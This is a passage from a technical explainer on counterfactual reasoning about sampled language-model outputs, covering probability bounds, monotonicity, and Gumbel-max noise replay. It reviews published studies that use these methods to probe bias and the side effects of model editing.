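The terms with "do" come from experiments and the others from the logs. Tian and Pearl derive these formulas by linear programming. They list the eight possible combinations of the cause and the two potential outcomes, require their probabilities to match the data, and find the largest and smallest values still possible. The bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

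Their paper also discusses a use of these bounds in court. Judges have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If there is no confounding, a risk ratio above 2 implies that PN is above one half, so the disease was more likely than not due to the exposure. The ratio gives only a lower bound on PN, so PN can be above one half even when the ratio is below 2. For the router pipeline, the ratio is 0.66/0.60 = 1.1, which implies only that PN is at least 0.09.

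Knowing part of a system's structure can narrow the bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops methods for doing this. We know the router pipeline's structure, but it narrows the bounds only slightly. A run's outcome changes only if the router changes its choice, which has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the answer depends on that choice, which has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying these probabilities gives a range from 0.06 to 0.72, compared with 0.06 to 0.74 from the totals alone.

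Knowing more about the run does not always narrow the range. If we know only the totals and that the run was right, the probability that it would still have been right is between 0.39 and 0.91. If we also learn from the log that it searched, the range becomes slightly wider, from 0.352 to 0.889. If we learn instead that it answered from memory, the range is narrower, from 2/3 to 1.

### When there is only one answer

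A step that the change does not reach keeps the same output, even if the step is random. Tian and Pearl call this the consistency condition. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) applies the same idea to changes that make no difference to a variable once certain other variables are fixed. The variable then has the same value for a given unit with or without the change, so any claim that the two values differ has probability zero.

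The distance between the two Fréchet bounds is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, which is 0.4 for the router and 0.1 for the answering call. The distance is zero if either version of a step is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output. If the edited version is deterministic, we know what the step would have produced. If only the original version is, its output is no evidence about the noise, so the counterfactual output has the edited version's ordinary probabilities.

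A step that is nearly deterministic has a narrow range too, unless the observed outcome was the unlikely one. Suppose a step fails 1% of the time under the original instruction and 50% of the time under an edited one. The probability that the same noise leads to failure under both is between 0 and 0.01. If a run did fail under the original instruction, we divide by 0.01 to get the probability that it would also have failed under the edited one, and the range becomes 0 to 1. The bounds are therefore least useful for rare failures, which are often the ones people want to explain.

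The third case is monotonicity, the assumption that a change affects outcomes in only one direction. For the router, this means the edit never turns "memory" into "search". That combination's cell is then zero, so a is 0.5, and the probability that the run would still have searched is exactly 5/6. If we also assume that a search never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the probability for the whole run is exactly 0.889, and only 6% of runs change their outcome.

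No experiment can confirm monotonicity. For example, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) notes that no trial can measure the probability that exercise would give diabetes to someone who would not otherwise have it. Researchers can only assume that probability is zero, based on what they know about the subject. But data can sometimes refute the assumption. Tian and Pearl show that if monotonicity holds, the overall success rate in the logs must lie between the success rates in the two experiments.

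The sampler's code is a better reason to assume monotonicity than the idea that searching never hurts, which is doubtful for a language model because a misleading document can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A sampler that uses one random number to choose between two options is monotone whatever the documents contain if it keeps the options in a fixed order, but not if it sorts them.

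Monotonicity gives a single answer only when there are two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag knew of no similar condition for three or more, so they proposed counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model as one way to satisfy it. The counterfactual is easier to identify when outcomes are continuous. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues study functions that turn each noise value into a different outcome, so the noise can be recovered exactly from the outcome, and they give conditions under which the counterfactual is then identified. The noise can't be recovered exactly from a sampled token, since every u below 0.6 makes the router search.

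### What different kinds of access allow

How much we can say about a run depends on what we can see and control. The table gives the result for our observed run at four levels of access. The last two rows assume the program uses the one-number sampler with a fixed order.

| What we have | What we can work out | Would the run have been right? |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs only | Estimates of how often each version is right | Probability between 0.39 and 0.91 |
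| Token probabilities at each step | The exact output distribution of each version, and bounds for each step | Probability between 0.352 and 0.889 |
| The sampler's code, but not the noise | The exact counterfactual probability | Probability 0.889 |
| The code, the saved noise and reproducible execution | What this run would have produced | Yes or no |

If we see only final outputs, we have to run each version many times. After a thousand runs of each, our estimate of the six-point difference would have a standard error of about two points. More runs would reduce this error but would not bring the bounds closer together. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* points out that repeated runs work well for multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, but not when the number of possible outputs is very large.

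Token probabilities remove the sampling error, and for longer texts they can also tighten the bounds. Suppose a model wrote a 100-token reply in which each token had probability 0.99 given the text before it, under both the original prompt and an edited one. The whole reply has a probability of about 0.37 under each prompt. If we apply the Fréchet bounds to the whole reply, the chance that the edited prompt would have led to the same reply is anywhere from 0 to 1. But if each token has its own independent noise, we can apply the bounds to one token at a time. The chance that a token stays the same is at least 0.98/0.99, so the chance that the whole reply stays the same is at least (0.98/0.99)^100, or about 0.36.

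If we know the sampler, including code details such as the order in which it lists the tokens, we can calculate a single probability, here 0.889, rather than bounds. About eight of every nine runs that searched and were right would also have been right with the edited instruction, but we cannot tell whether ours is one of the eight.

If the noise was saved as well, we can work out what would have happened in this run. For example, if the router's u was 0.55, it would have chosen to answer from memory under the edited instruction. If the answering call's u was 0.2, that answer would still have been right. A program may not reproduce its own output even with a saved seed, so its execution must also be reproducible.

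### Why software can be run twice

The case in the last row of the table is not available to medical researchers. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), a paper on which counterfactual probabilities we can infer from experiments, notes that nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them. So without further assumptions, we cannot learn from any experiment how often a person would respond if treated but not if untreated.

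Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which counterfactual distributions are realizable, meaning that an experimenter could sample them directly through some sequence of physical actions. A distribution is identified, by contrast, if we can calculate it from data we already have.

Their answer depends on the assumption that each unit, such as a patient, can go through a given causal mechanism only once. A patient who takes a drug and then an antidote could have developed a tolerance, so a second test would be like testing a different patient. From this assumption they prove that nobody can sample the outcomes of the same unit both with and without a treatment, even with the greatest possible control over the experiment.

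More counterfactuals are realizable than researchers used to think, because an experimenter can sometimes change the input to one mechanism and leave the rest alone. In a pipeline, we can let the router choose, record its choice, and then give the answering call a different input. If we make the answering call work from memory whenever the router chooses "search", it will be right 30% of the time. This is a counterfactual result about runs in which the router chose to search, and we can measure it directly because each step runs only once. But suppose we want the same percentage for only those runs that would also have been right after searching. The answering call would then have to run twice, with different inputs and the same noise. That is not realizable under the assumption that each step runs only once, so we can only bound the proportion between 2/9 and 1/3.

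Raghavan and Bareinboim give the example of a college that uses one model to screen applications for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. When an applicant is admitted but denied aid, the college wants to know whether they would still have been denied aid if they were of another race. It can test this by giving the two models copies of the same application with different names. In simulations, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of models with a fairness measure based on ordinary experiments, and nearly half still discriminated by more than the 5% threshold. Pairs trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed within the threshold.

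The assumption that a mechanism can act on a unit only once does not hold for software that saves its noise. We can run the answering call after a search, restore the same u, and run it again from memory. The program stays the same between the two calls, whereas a patient might change between treatments. By repeating this with the whole pipeline over many runs, we can measure the fraction of outcomes that change. For the one-number sampler with a fixed order, that fraction would approach 0.06, so we would no longer need the range from 0.06 to 0.74. Raghavan and Bareinboim do not prove this, since their paper is about physical experiments, but it follows from their definition once we drop the assumption.

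The 6% is specific to that program. A different sampler with the same probabilities could give a figure as high as 72%, and rerunning the first program would not reveal this. The assumption also applies to some parts of a pipeline. A hosted model that draws new noise on every call is like a new patient each time, and a step that sends an email cannot be undone. A counterfactual can be clearly defined and still be impossible to measure, so before using any counterfactual data, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) states exactly which actions an experimenter can take.

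Many pipelines combine the two kinds of step. Raghavan and Bareinboim's follow-up paper, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, studies what else we can identify or bound once we have some counterfactual data. Suppose a company runs the router on its own servers and saves the noise, but uses a hosted model for the answering call. It can rerun the router with the edited instruction and the saved noise. If the router still searches, the answering call would have had the same input, so the company knows the run would have been right without calling the hosted model again. If the router switches to memory, the chance of a right answer is between 22% and 33%.

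## How does the Gumbel-max model generate a counterfactual text?

The one-number sampler suits a router with two options. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and with this sampler the answer to a counterfactual question would depend on the order in which the program lists them. Gumbel-max removes this dependence by giving each token its own noise value. Oberst and Sontag proposed it as a causal model in 2019 and tried it on simulated patients. In 2024, Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. independently applied it to language models.

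### The sampling equation

Let pₖ be the probability of token k, and gₖ its noise. The sampler outputs

token = the k with the largest value of log pₖ + gₖ

The noise values are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Nearly nine in ten values lie between −1 and 3. A program can produce a value from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 by computing g = −log(−log u). The program can also add the noise to the model's scores, divided by the temperature, instead of to the log-probabilities. The two differ by the same constant for every token, so the same token has the highest total.

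The toy support agent had scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. Suppose the four noise values are 0.2, 1.6, −0.3 and 0.9. Adding these to the scores gives 2.7, 2.95, 0.7 and −0.1, so the agent escalates, although looking up the order was three times as likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores would double and the noise would stay the same, giving sums of 5.2, 4.3, 1.7 and −1.1, so the agent would have looked up the order instead.

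To see why this procedure picks each token with the right probability, we can turn it into a race. Give token k the finishing time

tₖ = (−log uₖ) / pₖ

The sum log pₖ + gₖ is equal to −log tₖ, so the token with the largest sum is the one with the shortest time. The quantity −log u exceeds any positive number t with probability e^(−t), so token k is still running at time t with probability e^(−pₖt). Token k wins if it finishes at some time t while all the others are still running:

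P(k wins) = ∫ pₖ e^(−pₖt) × ∏ⱼ≠ₖ e^(−pⱼt) dt = pₖ ∫ e^(−t) dt = pₖ

where the integrals run from 0 to infinity. The exponents add up to −t because the probabilities add up to 1.

Ravfogel and colleagues give a longer proof with Gumbel densities and also use a converse that goes back to the psychologist John Yellott. Suppose a sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the largest sum. With more than two tokens, it reproduces the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. Normally distributed noise, which Thurstone used in his original model of human choice, would give slightly wrong frequencies. Gumbel-max is therefore the only option among samplers that add noise this way, but a program can also sample in other ways, as the one-number sampler does.

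### Why the observed token gives way only to a rising one

Suppose the observed token was i, and a change to the prompt or the model turns the probabilities p into p′. Oberst and Sontag compare the factors by which the probabilities change. A sampler has counterfactual stability if, for every other token j,

p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ implies that the counterfactual token is not j

The proof that Gumbel-max has this property takes a few lines. Token i won in the observed run, so

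log pᵢ + gᵢ > log pⱼ + gⱼ

Now suppose that j would win after the change, with the same noise. Then

log p′ⱼ + gⱼ > log p′ᵢ + gᵢ

If we add the two inequalities, the noise cancels, and what remains is

log p′ⱼ − log pⱼ > log p′ᵢ − log pᵢ

This means that p′ⱼ/pⱼ is greater than p′ᵢ/pᵢ. So j can replace i only if j's probability grew by a larger factor than i's, or shrank by a smaller one. The same argument holds for any noise that we add to the log-probabilities and then hold fixed, whether or not it follows a Gumbel distribution.

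When the toy agent's temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises by a factor of 1.36. The probability of escalating falls to 0.43 of its former value, that of asking for clarification to 0.30, and that of denying to 0.04. An agent that escalated at temperature 1 would therefore either escalate or look up the order at 0.5. An agent that looked up the order would certainly do so again.

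The same reasoning shows that Gumbel-max would never switch from the observed second value to the third in the four-value example. The one-number sampler, whose answer depended on the order in which the values were listed, made that switch under one order even though the third value's probability had fallen and the second's had not.

Chatzi and colleagues point out that truncated sampling can break the stability guarantee. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program keeps only the top two and picks the first. After a change, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.16 and 0.24, so the third token replaces the second in the top two. The probabilities of the first and third tokens have both grown by a factor of 1.2, so under stability the third could not be chosen instead of the first. But the third token was excluded from the observed run, so the result of that run doesn't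 limit its noise, and it may now be chosen.

### How often the same token wins twice

Stability excludes some outcomes without giving probabilities for the others, and *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* objects that Gumbel-max fills this gap with constraints of its own. Those constraints have a simple form. To find the probability that token i wins both before and after a change, we need it to beat every other token k twice:

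gᵢ > gₖ + log(pₖ/pᵢ) and gᵢ > gₖ + log(p′ₖ/p′ᵢ)

Both conditions hold when gᵢ is greater than gₖ plus the larger of the two logarithms. But that is also the condition for i to win a single Gumbel-max draw in which each token k has the weight max(pₖ/pᵢ, p′ₖ/p′ᵢ). The weight of i itself is 1. A token wins such a draw with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, so

P(i wins both times) = 1 / Σₖ max(pₖ/pᵢ, p′ₖ/p′ᵢ)

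If we already know that i won the first time, we divide by pᵢ.

For the router, p is 0.6 for "search" and 0.4 for "memory", and p′ is 0.5 for each. Relative to "search", which has weight 1, the weight of "memory" is the larger of 0.4/0.6 and 0.5/0.5, which is also 1. The total weight is 2, so the router searches under both instructions with probability 1/2. Given that it searched in the observed run, the probability that it would still have searched under the other instruction is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6.

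For the answering call, the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one is the larger of 0.1/0.9 and 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The joint probability is 1/(1 + 7/3) = 0.3, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1/3. The one-number sampler with a fixed order gave the same numbers, so the probability that the observed run would have been right with the edited instruction is again 0.889. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are two options. Monotonicity allows only one value for each of these probabilities, so the two samplers must agree.

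With more options, Gumbel-max favours the observed outcome, but not always as much as the Fréchet bounds allow. A toy agent that escalated at temperature 1 would have escalated at temperature 0.5 with probability 0.42, and otherwise would have looked up the order. In the example with four values, the second value's own probability did not change, so the bounds would allow it to be chosen again every time. Under Gumbel-max, it would have been chosen again with probability 0.77, and the fourth value would have been chosen instead with probability 0.23.

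We can check these counterfactual probabilities by averaging them over all observed runs. Oberst and Sontag show that the average must equal the interventional distribution, so a program that fails this check has an error. For the router, five-sixths of the 60% of runs that searched would search again, and none of the 40% that used memory would switch to searching. The total is 50%, which is the router's ordinary rate of searching under the edited instruction.

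Over a long text, even a small chance of a change at each token adds up. After the first difference, the model is continuing a different text, so its probabilities may change much more.

### Storing the noise

Chatzi and colleagues build Gumbel-max into the sampler before the run so that they can reuse the actual noise afterwards. Storing all the noise values would take a lot of memory, because each position in the text has one for every token in the vocabulary. A 500-token reply with a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 50 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes each. Their program instead saves the state of the pseudo-random generator at each position and regenerates the values from it. They report that each state takes 16 integers in PyTorch, the library they use, so the same reply needs 8,000 integers.

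To generate a counterfactual, their Algorithm 1 takes the saved states, the original text and a change at position i. It then works through the positions in order:

1. Before position i, it copies the original tokens.
2. At position i, it puts in the changed text.
3. At each later position j, it restores the generator to the state saved for position j and regenerates the Gumbel values. It runs the network on the new text so far to get new probabilities, adds the noise to their logarithms, and appends the token with the largest sum.
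4. It stops when it produces the token that marks the end of the text, or reaches the maximum length.

The network has to run again for every position after the change, so a counterfactual takes about as much computation as an ordinary reply. Resetting the original seed and having the model continue the edited text would misalign the noise. The first token after the edit would get the noise used for the first token of the original reply, and every later token would be off by the same number of positions. Even Algorithm 1 matches noise to tokens only by position, which becomes questionable once the new text has gained or lost a word.

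With the noise saved, steps 1 to 4 contain no randomness. If the program runs reproducibly, they produce a single text, which is the one this sampler would have produced in that run.

### Inferring the noise from the text

Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text whose noise values were not recorded. The text limits what those values could have been, because the token that appears at each position must have had the largest sum. They sample noise values from their probability distribution given this condition.

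One way to do that is to draw complete sets of Gumbel values and throw away every set in which another token wins. For a token with probability 0.001, this takes about a thousand attempts. Their faster method relies on a convenient fact about Gumbel values: the size of the largest sum is independent of which token has it. At each position, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw the winning sum from a standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the observed token.
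2. Draw the sum for each other token k from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log pₖ and truncated so that it cannot exceed the winning sum.
3. Subtract log pₖ from each sum to get the noise.

The text gives no information about the noise at positions beyond its end, so the method draws new values for those positions. It then runs the changed model with all the noise values, as in stored replay.

In the router's observed run, "search" won the race. Its finishing time T has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and "memory" finished later by an amount X, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1/0.4 = 2.5. The edit lowers the probability of "search" from 0.6 to 0.5, which multiplies its time by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. It raises the probability of "memory" from 0.4 to 0.5, which multiplies its time by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

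If we draw T = 0.5 and X = 2, the new times are 0.6 for "search" and 2.0 for "memory", so the router would still have searched. If we draw T = 2 and X = 0.5, the new times are 2.4 and 2.0, so the router would have used memory. Both draws are consistent with the log. Over many draws, the router searches five times out of six, which matches the formula.

Each set of inferred noise gives one counterfactual text, but different sets can give different texts, so the result is a distribution over texts. At most one of those sets matches the noise the program actually used. With stored noise, an operator can work out what would have happened in the run, whereas inferred noise gives only the probabilities of different texts.

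A more surprising text gives us more information about the noise that produced it. The winning sum of log-probability and noise has the same standard Gumbel distribution whichever token wins, so the noise of an observed token with probability pᵢ is a standard Gumbel value plus −log pᵢ. For a token with probability 0.99, this added term is 0.01, so we learn almost nothing. For a token with probability 0.01, it is 4.6, which is enough to make that token likely to win again in many other contexts.

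The advantage of inference is that it works on any text whose token probabilities we can compute, including text that a person wrote. It assumes a Gumbel-max sampler and needs the right probabilities. Oberst and Sontag show how wrong probabilities can mislead, using 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They used records that left out blood glucose to estimate how patients respond to treatment, then learned a treatment policy from those estimates. The inferred counterfactuals implied that about a tenth of the patients had died but would have lived under the new policy. In fact, the policy was worse than the doctors'. One such patient's records show why, since glucose was dangerously low when the policy would have stopped treatment. A language model computes its token probabilities directly, so nobody has to estimate them.

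### Do counterfactual texts stay close to the original?

Chatzi and colleagues tested reusing stored noise on two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the stored noise, it followed the original through the voyage and the sighting of the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love, and he came back to her.

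A name should make no difference to whether a story ends happily. Because the noise was the same, the new ending must come from the name's effect on the model's probabilities. The name only has to change which of two tokens with close scores is chosen at one step, because the later tokens depend on that choice. The new ending therefore doesn't show that the model associates "Maeve" with happy endings.

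Their larger test used 2,000 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each reply, they replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half with another plausible token, and did the same separately in the second half. They then regenerated everything after the replacement, once with new noise and once with the original noise. They compared each result with the original ending by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, adjusted for length.

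Over the 4,000 comparisons, the counterfactual endings were closer to the original on average than the interventional ones. This was true for both models at every temperature tested, and also with top-k and top-p sampling, where stability is not guaranteed. A one-number sampler on Llama produced endings closer to the original than fresh noise did, but less close than Gumbel-max did.

These results confirm that reusing noise visibly affects real text. This does not follow from the theory alone, because the probabilities might have changed so much that the noise hardly mattered. The results are not evidence that the counterfactual texts are correct. A counterfactual text is correct by definition when the sampler really is Gumbel-max and the noise was recorded, however much the text differs from the original.

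### Changing the sex or race of fictional people

Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people, listing age, sex, citizenship, race and then other attributes, including occupation, income and education. After dropping people with no income, they had 114 records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They changed one person's sex or race and regenerated the text after it with the same noise.

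Most of Llama's fictional men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The effect was moderate, and it varied more when attributes such as occupation could also change. Ministral would have given American Indian and Native Hawaiian characters more education if they had belonged to any other race, and Asian American characters less education. The Asian American characters' occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities if they had been Black.

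In Llama's original records, men and women had exactly the same median income, so comparing the medians would have suggested no bias. Regenerating each record many times with fresh noise would also show how changing a person's sex affects income on average, but reusing the original noise shows the effect for each fictional person, such as whether a particular nurse would have earned more as a man. The study used few records, from three prompts per model, so it is better evidence that the method can be used this way than of how biased the two models are.

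### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt the same. Several techniques are meant to alter one aspect of a model's behaviour without affecting the rest. One of them, MEMIT, rewrites a particular fact by adjusting some of the network's weights. They used it to insert into GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, the false claim that the Louvre is in Rome and, in a separate edit, that koalas live in New Zealand. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's internal representations while it runs, either towards honesty or from male to female biographies. Finally, they compared Llama 3 8B with its developer's instruction-trained version.

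For each pair of models, the original model continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens. The noise was then inferred under the original model and replayed in the changed one. With the same noise, the original model would reproduce its own sentence exactly, so any difference comes from the edit. If both models had been sampled independently, most sentences would have differed even without an edit.

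Every technique had side effects. MEMIT's were the smallest, with an edit distance of 10 to 15% on sentences that mostly had nothing to do with the Louvre or koalas. Many of these sentences came out identical, but others changed. For example, the original GPT2-XL wrote that the species *Naarda plenirena* was native to Mexico and Central America, but after the koala edit it wrote Switzerland and Italy.

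They then looked at 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals put the Louvre in Rome and the rest still had it in Paris. Other details often changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a Pope Hadrian.

Edit distance can exaggerate the size of these side effects. If an edit changes one token early in a sentence, the continuation may differ completely, even if the original and edited models would produce the same later tokens given the same beginning. The paper notes that slight differences accumulate in this way. The figures are better evidence of how often an edit disturbs an unrelated sentence than of how much it has changed the model's knowledge.

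### Later tests on newer models

The later tests, also on small open models, show that sharing noise preserves wording more reliably than meaning. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the gender-steering experiment on 250 biographies generated by GPT2-XL. They inferred the noise as Ravfogel and colleagues had, and used a classifier to identify each person's profession. The most likely profession in the counterfactual biographies differed from the original in 40% of cases. In a second test, they replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and classified the emotion in the continuation. The most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases for GPT2-XL and 37% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model from 2024.

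Some of those changes may be real effects of the edit. But the inferred noise did little to help predict the profession. Knowing the original biography made its profession more probable in the counterfactual than in a fresh run in only 59% of cases. Gumbel-max assigns noise to individual tokens and does not link different wordings of the same idea.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses inferred noise with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. It aims to show students a better version of their own summary of a passage, in wording close to the original. The program infers the noise as if the model had written the student's summary, changes the score requested in the prompt, and generates a new summary with the same noise. It uses a shortcut that approximates the method of Ravfogel and colleagues.

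Noise alone did little to keep Llama close to the student's text. With the inferred noise but no summary in the prompt, the similarity between the two versions was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a prompt that included the summary and asked for minimal changes, but no inferred noise, it was 0.31. With both the summary and the noise, it rose to 0.61. McNichols and colleagues suggest that when the model assigns the student's words low probability, the inferred noise is volatile and can disrupt the new text. That fits the calculation above, in which an unlikely token receives a very large noise value. The model then applies that value at the next position in the count, whether or not the word belongs there.

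Their program also multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor, set to 0.1 for the summaries in their main comparison. Only the ranking of the sums matters, so this has the same effect as dividing the model's scores by 0.1, or sampling at a temperature of 0.1. Because the temperature changes along with the requested score, the output is not what the model would have written if only that score had changed.

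After training on student writing, Llama reached a similarity of 0.80, but the scores of its new versions had no relation to the scores requested. A further round of training, on pairs of better and worse matches to a requested score, made the two related again but lowered similarity to 0.39. Four teachers then compared 50 of the program's rewrites with ones from the prompt that asked for minimal changes. They judged the program's version closer to the student's in 64 comparisons and the other version closer in 39, and saw no difference in 97. McNichols and colleagues do not claim to have found what a student would have written. Students plan and revise, while the model standing in for them writes one token at a time.

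## What changes with another sampler or a coarser description of the output?

A three-token example shows how much the answer about one run can depend on the sampler. The tokens have probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the original prompt and p′ = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) under a changed prompt. The program output token 1 with the original prompt, and we want to know what it would have output with the changed one.

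### Four answers to one question

| How the two draws are linked | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Satisfies stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.769 | 0 | 0.231 | Yes |
| Maximal coupling | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| One-number sampler, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| One-number sampler, order 2, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

The change multiplies the probability of token 1 by 0.8, token 2 by 0.67 and token 3 by 2. Under stability, token 1 can therefore change only to token 3.

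For Gumbel-max, the weights relative to token 1 are 0.6 for token 2 and 1 for token 3. Token 1 wins both times with probability 1/(1 + 0.6 + 1) = 0.385, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.769.

A maximal coupling makes the two draws agree as often as the probabilities allow. For every token, the probability that both draws select it reaches the upper Fréchet bound. Here the bounds are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the draws agree 80% of the time. Tokens 1 and 2 each lose 0.1 of probability, all of which goes to token 3. A draw of token 1 therefore stays the same with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and otherwise becomes token 3. A maximal coupling always satisfies stability, because it moves probability only from tokens that became less likely to tokens that became more likely.

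The one-number sampler, which statisticians call inverse-CDF or inverse transform sampling, picked token 1 because u was below 0.5. After the change, token 1 runs from 0 to 0.4 and token 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, so a fifth of the values of u below 0.5 now give token 2, which violates stability. If the tokens are instead listed in the order 2, 1, 3, token 1 runs from 0.3 to 0.8 before the change and from 0.2 to 0.6 after it. Two-fifths of the values between 0.3 and 0.8 then give token 3, and none give token 2. This order satisfies stability because it ranks the tokens from lowest to highest by the ratio of their new probability to their old one. A different change would require a different order, so a sampler with a fixed order cannot satisfy stability for every change.

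Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, find every coupling that satisfies stability. They treat the joint probabilities as unknowns, set those that stability excludes to zero, and compute the largest and smallest values the counterfactual probability can take. In the three-token case, the probability of keeping token 1 ranges from 0 to 0.8 without stability and from 0.6 to 0.8 with it. The maximal coupling and the order 2, 1, 3 give the two ends of the narrower range. Oberst and Sontag had asked whether Gumbel-max was the only mechanism that satisfies stability, and Haugh and Singal's calculations showed that it is not.

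*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* gives a recipe for imposing stability without noise. With token 2 excluded, the recipe gives tokens 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each, which is outside this range. If we apply it to every possible observation and average the results, token 2 appears 6% of the time after the change, although the changed model outputs it 20% of the time. No sampler with the right probabilities could behave this way, though someone who only wants a text close to the original may not mind.

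### Long vocabularies and truncated ones

Chatzi and colleagues tested the one-number sampler partly in response to Haugh and Singal's criticism of stability. They kept the vocabulary in a fixed order, and the endings were less similar to the originals than with Gumbel-max.

The length of the list may explain the difference. Suppose an edit moves 0.01 of probability from a token near the top of the list to one near the bottom. Every boundary between them shifts by 0.01. If the observed token lies between them and has probability 0.005, its old and new stretches do not overlap, so the one-number sampler always replaces it, even though its own probability did not change. Gumbel-max would keep it with probability 1/1.01, or about 99%.

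Top-k and top-p sampling can break the stability guarantee, and they change the counterfactual probabilities even when it holds. If the program keeps only the two most probable tokens, the original draw is between tokens 1 and 2, and the new one is between tokens 1 and 3. Token 1 was not compared with token 3 in the observed run, so its selection gives us less information about the new draw. Under Gumbel-max, the probability of keeping token 1 falls from 0.769 to 0.615. Replaying a run exactly therefore requires recording the truncation settings as well as the noise.

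### When stability permits the wrong outcome

Haugh and Singal argue that stability needs to be justified by domain knowledge, and that it can permit outcomes it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose a patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows a "bad" outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not that of "bad".

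Under Gumbel-max, the probability of "bad" for this patient is about 6%. Under the one-number sampler, it is zero if the sampler lists the outcomes from worst to best. The patient's u was between 0.2 and 0.5, and with treatment those values lead to "better" two-thirds of the time and "best" otherwise. The order was arbitrary for tokens, but here it carries medical information.

*TACC* (Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel, 2026) develops this idea into a rule for choosing a coupling. The rule uses Gumbel-max for outcomes with no order, such as loan products, and a single shared threshold for ordered ones, such as credit-risk tiers. If unordered options fall into ordered groups, the threshold picks the group and Gumbel-max picks the option within it. In tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic systems, the wrong coupling made counterfactual errors three to nine times larger even when it fitted the data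 equally well, and more data did not remove the error.

The type of outcome is a weaker guide to the right coupling for language models. If a model grades complaints from 1 to 5, the grades have an order, but the sampler treats them as five unrelated tokens. If the program samples with Gumbel-max, then Gumbel-max is the right coupling for its grades, even if a shared threshold would describe a human assessor better.

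*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a different restriction, called counterfactual monotonicity. The counterfactual probability of the observed outcome cannot be lower than its ordinary probability after the change, and the counterfactual probability of any other outcome that was possible in the observed run cannot exceed its own ordinary probability. Gumbel-max breaks this rule in Beckers's example where the observed outcome becomes impossible, because it raises the probability of one alternative from 0.6 to 0.65. But the rule would not exclude the 6% chance of a bad outcome for the patient above, since the ordinary chance is 20%.

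*A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (Haugh and Singal, 2024) shows how much these assumptions matter. A casino secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one, winning more on higher rolls, and a court wants to know how much it gained by cheating. In one case, the casino uses the loaded die 80% of the time and wins 105 over 30 rolls, exactly what a fair die would earn on average. Subtracting that average from the actual winnings gives an estimated gain of zero. Over all possible couplings, the expected gain is between about −8 and 18, and assuming stability narrows this range to between 14 and 18.

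Whether the court should accept the narrower range depends on how the casino generates its rolls. With physical dice, Haugh and Singal think the two dice may well be independent, which would violate stability. They expect an online casino's program to use one random number for whichever die is in play. The coupling matters less as the record grows, and over an unlimited number of rolls the average gain per roll is the same under every coupling.

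### Choosing a mechanism for a purpose

Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* that no sampler with reusable noise can give a maximal coupling for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. The maximal coupling in the table therefore cannot serve as a general-purpose sampler.

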